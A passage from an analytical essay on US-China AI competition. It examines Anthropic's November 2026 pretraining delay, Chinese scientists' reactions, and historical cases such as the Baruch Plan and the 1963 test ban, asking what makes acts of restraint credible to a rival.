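On November 30 Amodei announced a more concrete step, delaying the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage that builds a model's basic abilities. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research.

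Smaller research projects continued, so the company would recover some of the lost time. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement the same day. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the statement as proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become.

Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so a six-week delay equals about 12 to 23 percent of the lead. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, so the delay had a real commercial cost. But in the previous section's example, a halt had to last 10 months before China could rule out a racing government, and this delay was far shorter.

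Senior Chinese AI scientists rejected the idea of slowing down at a forum in Hong Kong soon afterwards. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, as saying "Development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

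Both men also favored working with the United States on safety, and Gong wanted the two governments to agree on which AI accidents to report. Their tone was milder than that of the September editorials, but scientists and state newspapers have different roles, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic's delay had made its motives more believable.

Like the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combined restraint with pressure on China. It supported coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls" and repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Eleven days earlier, the US rule on foreign data centers had taken effect, addressing the remote access that Amodei had complained about in September. There is no evidence that he caused the rule, but a Chinese official who already thought that the labs and the government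 worked together could easily connect it to him.

Chinese labs were facing delays they had not chosen. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could push it into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. Beijing could conclude that Washington was delaying Anthropic's Chinese competitors by months while Anthropic slowed by weeks.

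ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American labs could slow down without losing their lead, because Chinese labs depend on following them. If American labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of models to learn from. That makes a slowdown easier to defend in Washington but a weaker signal of restraint to Beijing, because even an American government that wanted to win could slow down without losing its lead.

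### What the believed cases had in common

| Act of restraint | Cost to the side holding back | Could the rival check? | What it asked of the rival | Attached advantage | How the rival read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | High, but only at the end | Not at first | Open up before the US disarmed | The US kept its bombs until controls worked | A trap |
| Nixon, 1969 | Low | Only in part | Nothing | Little | Some officials saw a cover |
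| Kennedy, 1963 | Low | Yes | No atmospheric tests | Little over Moscow, much over Beijing | Moscow accepted it, Beijing called it a fraud |
| Gorbachev, 1988 | High | Yes | Nothing | Budget savings | Belief grew slowly |
| Labs' call, September 2026 | Low | There was little to check | Eventual coordination | Chip controls and a wider lead | A plan to contain China |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Moderate | Hard from outside | Nothing directly | Continued export controls | Chinese scientists declined to follow |

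Both of the believed acts were easy to check, and neither gave the state that took it much advantage over the rival it was meant to reassure. The Chinese reaction in 1963 is especially useful evidence because China could check one of these acts just as easily, but stood to lose by it and was not reassured. The size of the sacrifice does not separate the believed acts from the others, since Kennedy gave up little and Moscow accepted his promise.

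A rival could believe an act of restraint without being asked to match it, and neither Nixon nor Gorbachev asked for that. The 1963 condition helped because both sides could meet it immediately, whereas in 1946 the United States wanted the Soviet Union to go first.

Six cases are too few to prove any of this, and the timing also differed. Kennedy spoke after a crisis had frightened both governments. Gorbachev had already signed a treaty eliminating an entire class of missiles. The Baruch Plan came while the wartime alliance was breaking up, when Moscow might have distrusted even a much fairer offer.

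### Whether Beijing would read a government's act as it read a company's

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. Stan observes that the ministry was treating a personal blog post like White House policy. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) reminded readers of Anthropic's classified work and its Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

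Chinese commentators held this view even though the American government openly disagreed with the labs. Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would take the lead. Experts quoted by Global Times argued that those who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop both wanted to contain China. Under that interpretation, a reader could see an American halt and an American sprint as equally hostile.

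A government that seized a lab would escape some of the suspicion. It would not be trying to please shareholders or win favorable rules for itself, so two of the three motives that China Daily alleged would mostly disappear. The third, blunting China's progress, would remain, and it worries Beijing most. The government's intelligence agencies and armed forces could also use the lab's models. If the Cairo Review is right about how Beijing would read the Fable 5 restriction, an official safety explanation would not remove Beijing's fear.

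Some experts on China would avoid making restraint depend on trust. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and officials, and suggested starting with cybersecurity practices and measures against terrorist misuse. Matt Sheehan described how each country could reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. China could accept that approach without believing an American explanation, but would also be free to keep advancing while the seized lab stood idle.

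Unlike a company, Washington could also change the chip rules. It could suspend the limits on rented foreign computing power for as long as both countries kept to training limits that each could check. A government trying to win the AI race would be reluctant to give China that computing power, so the offer would be more believable than a halt alone. It would also be harder to defend at home, where Johnson and other politicians already argue that caution would let China win.
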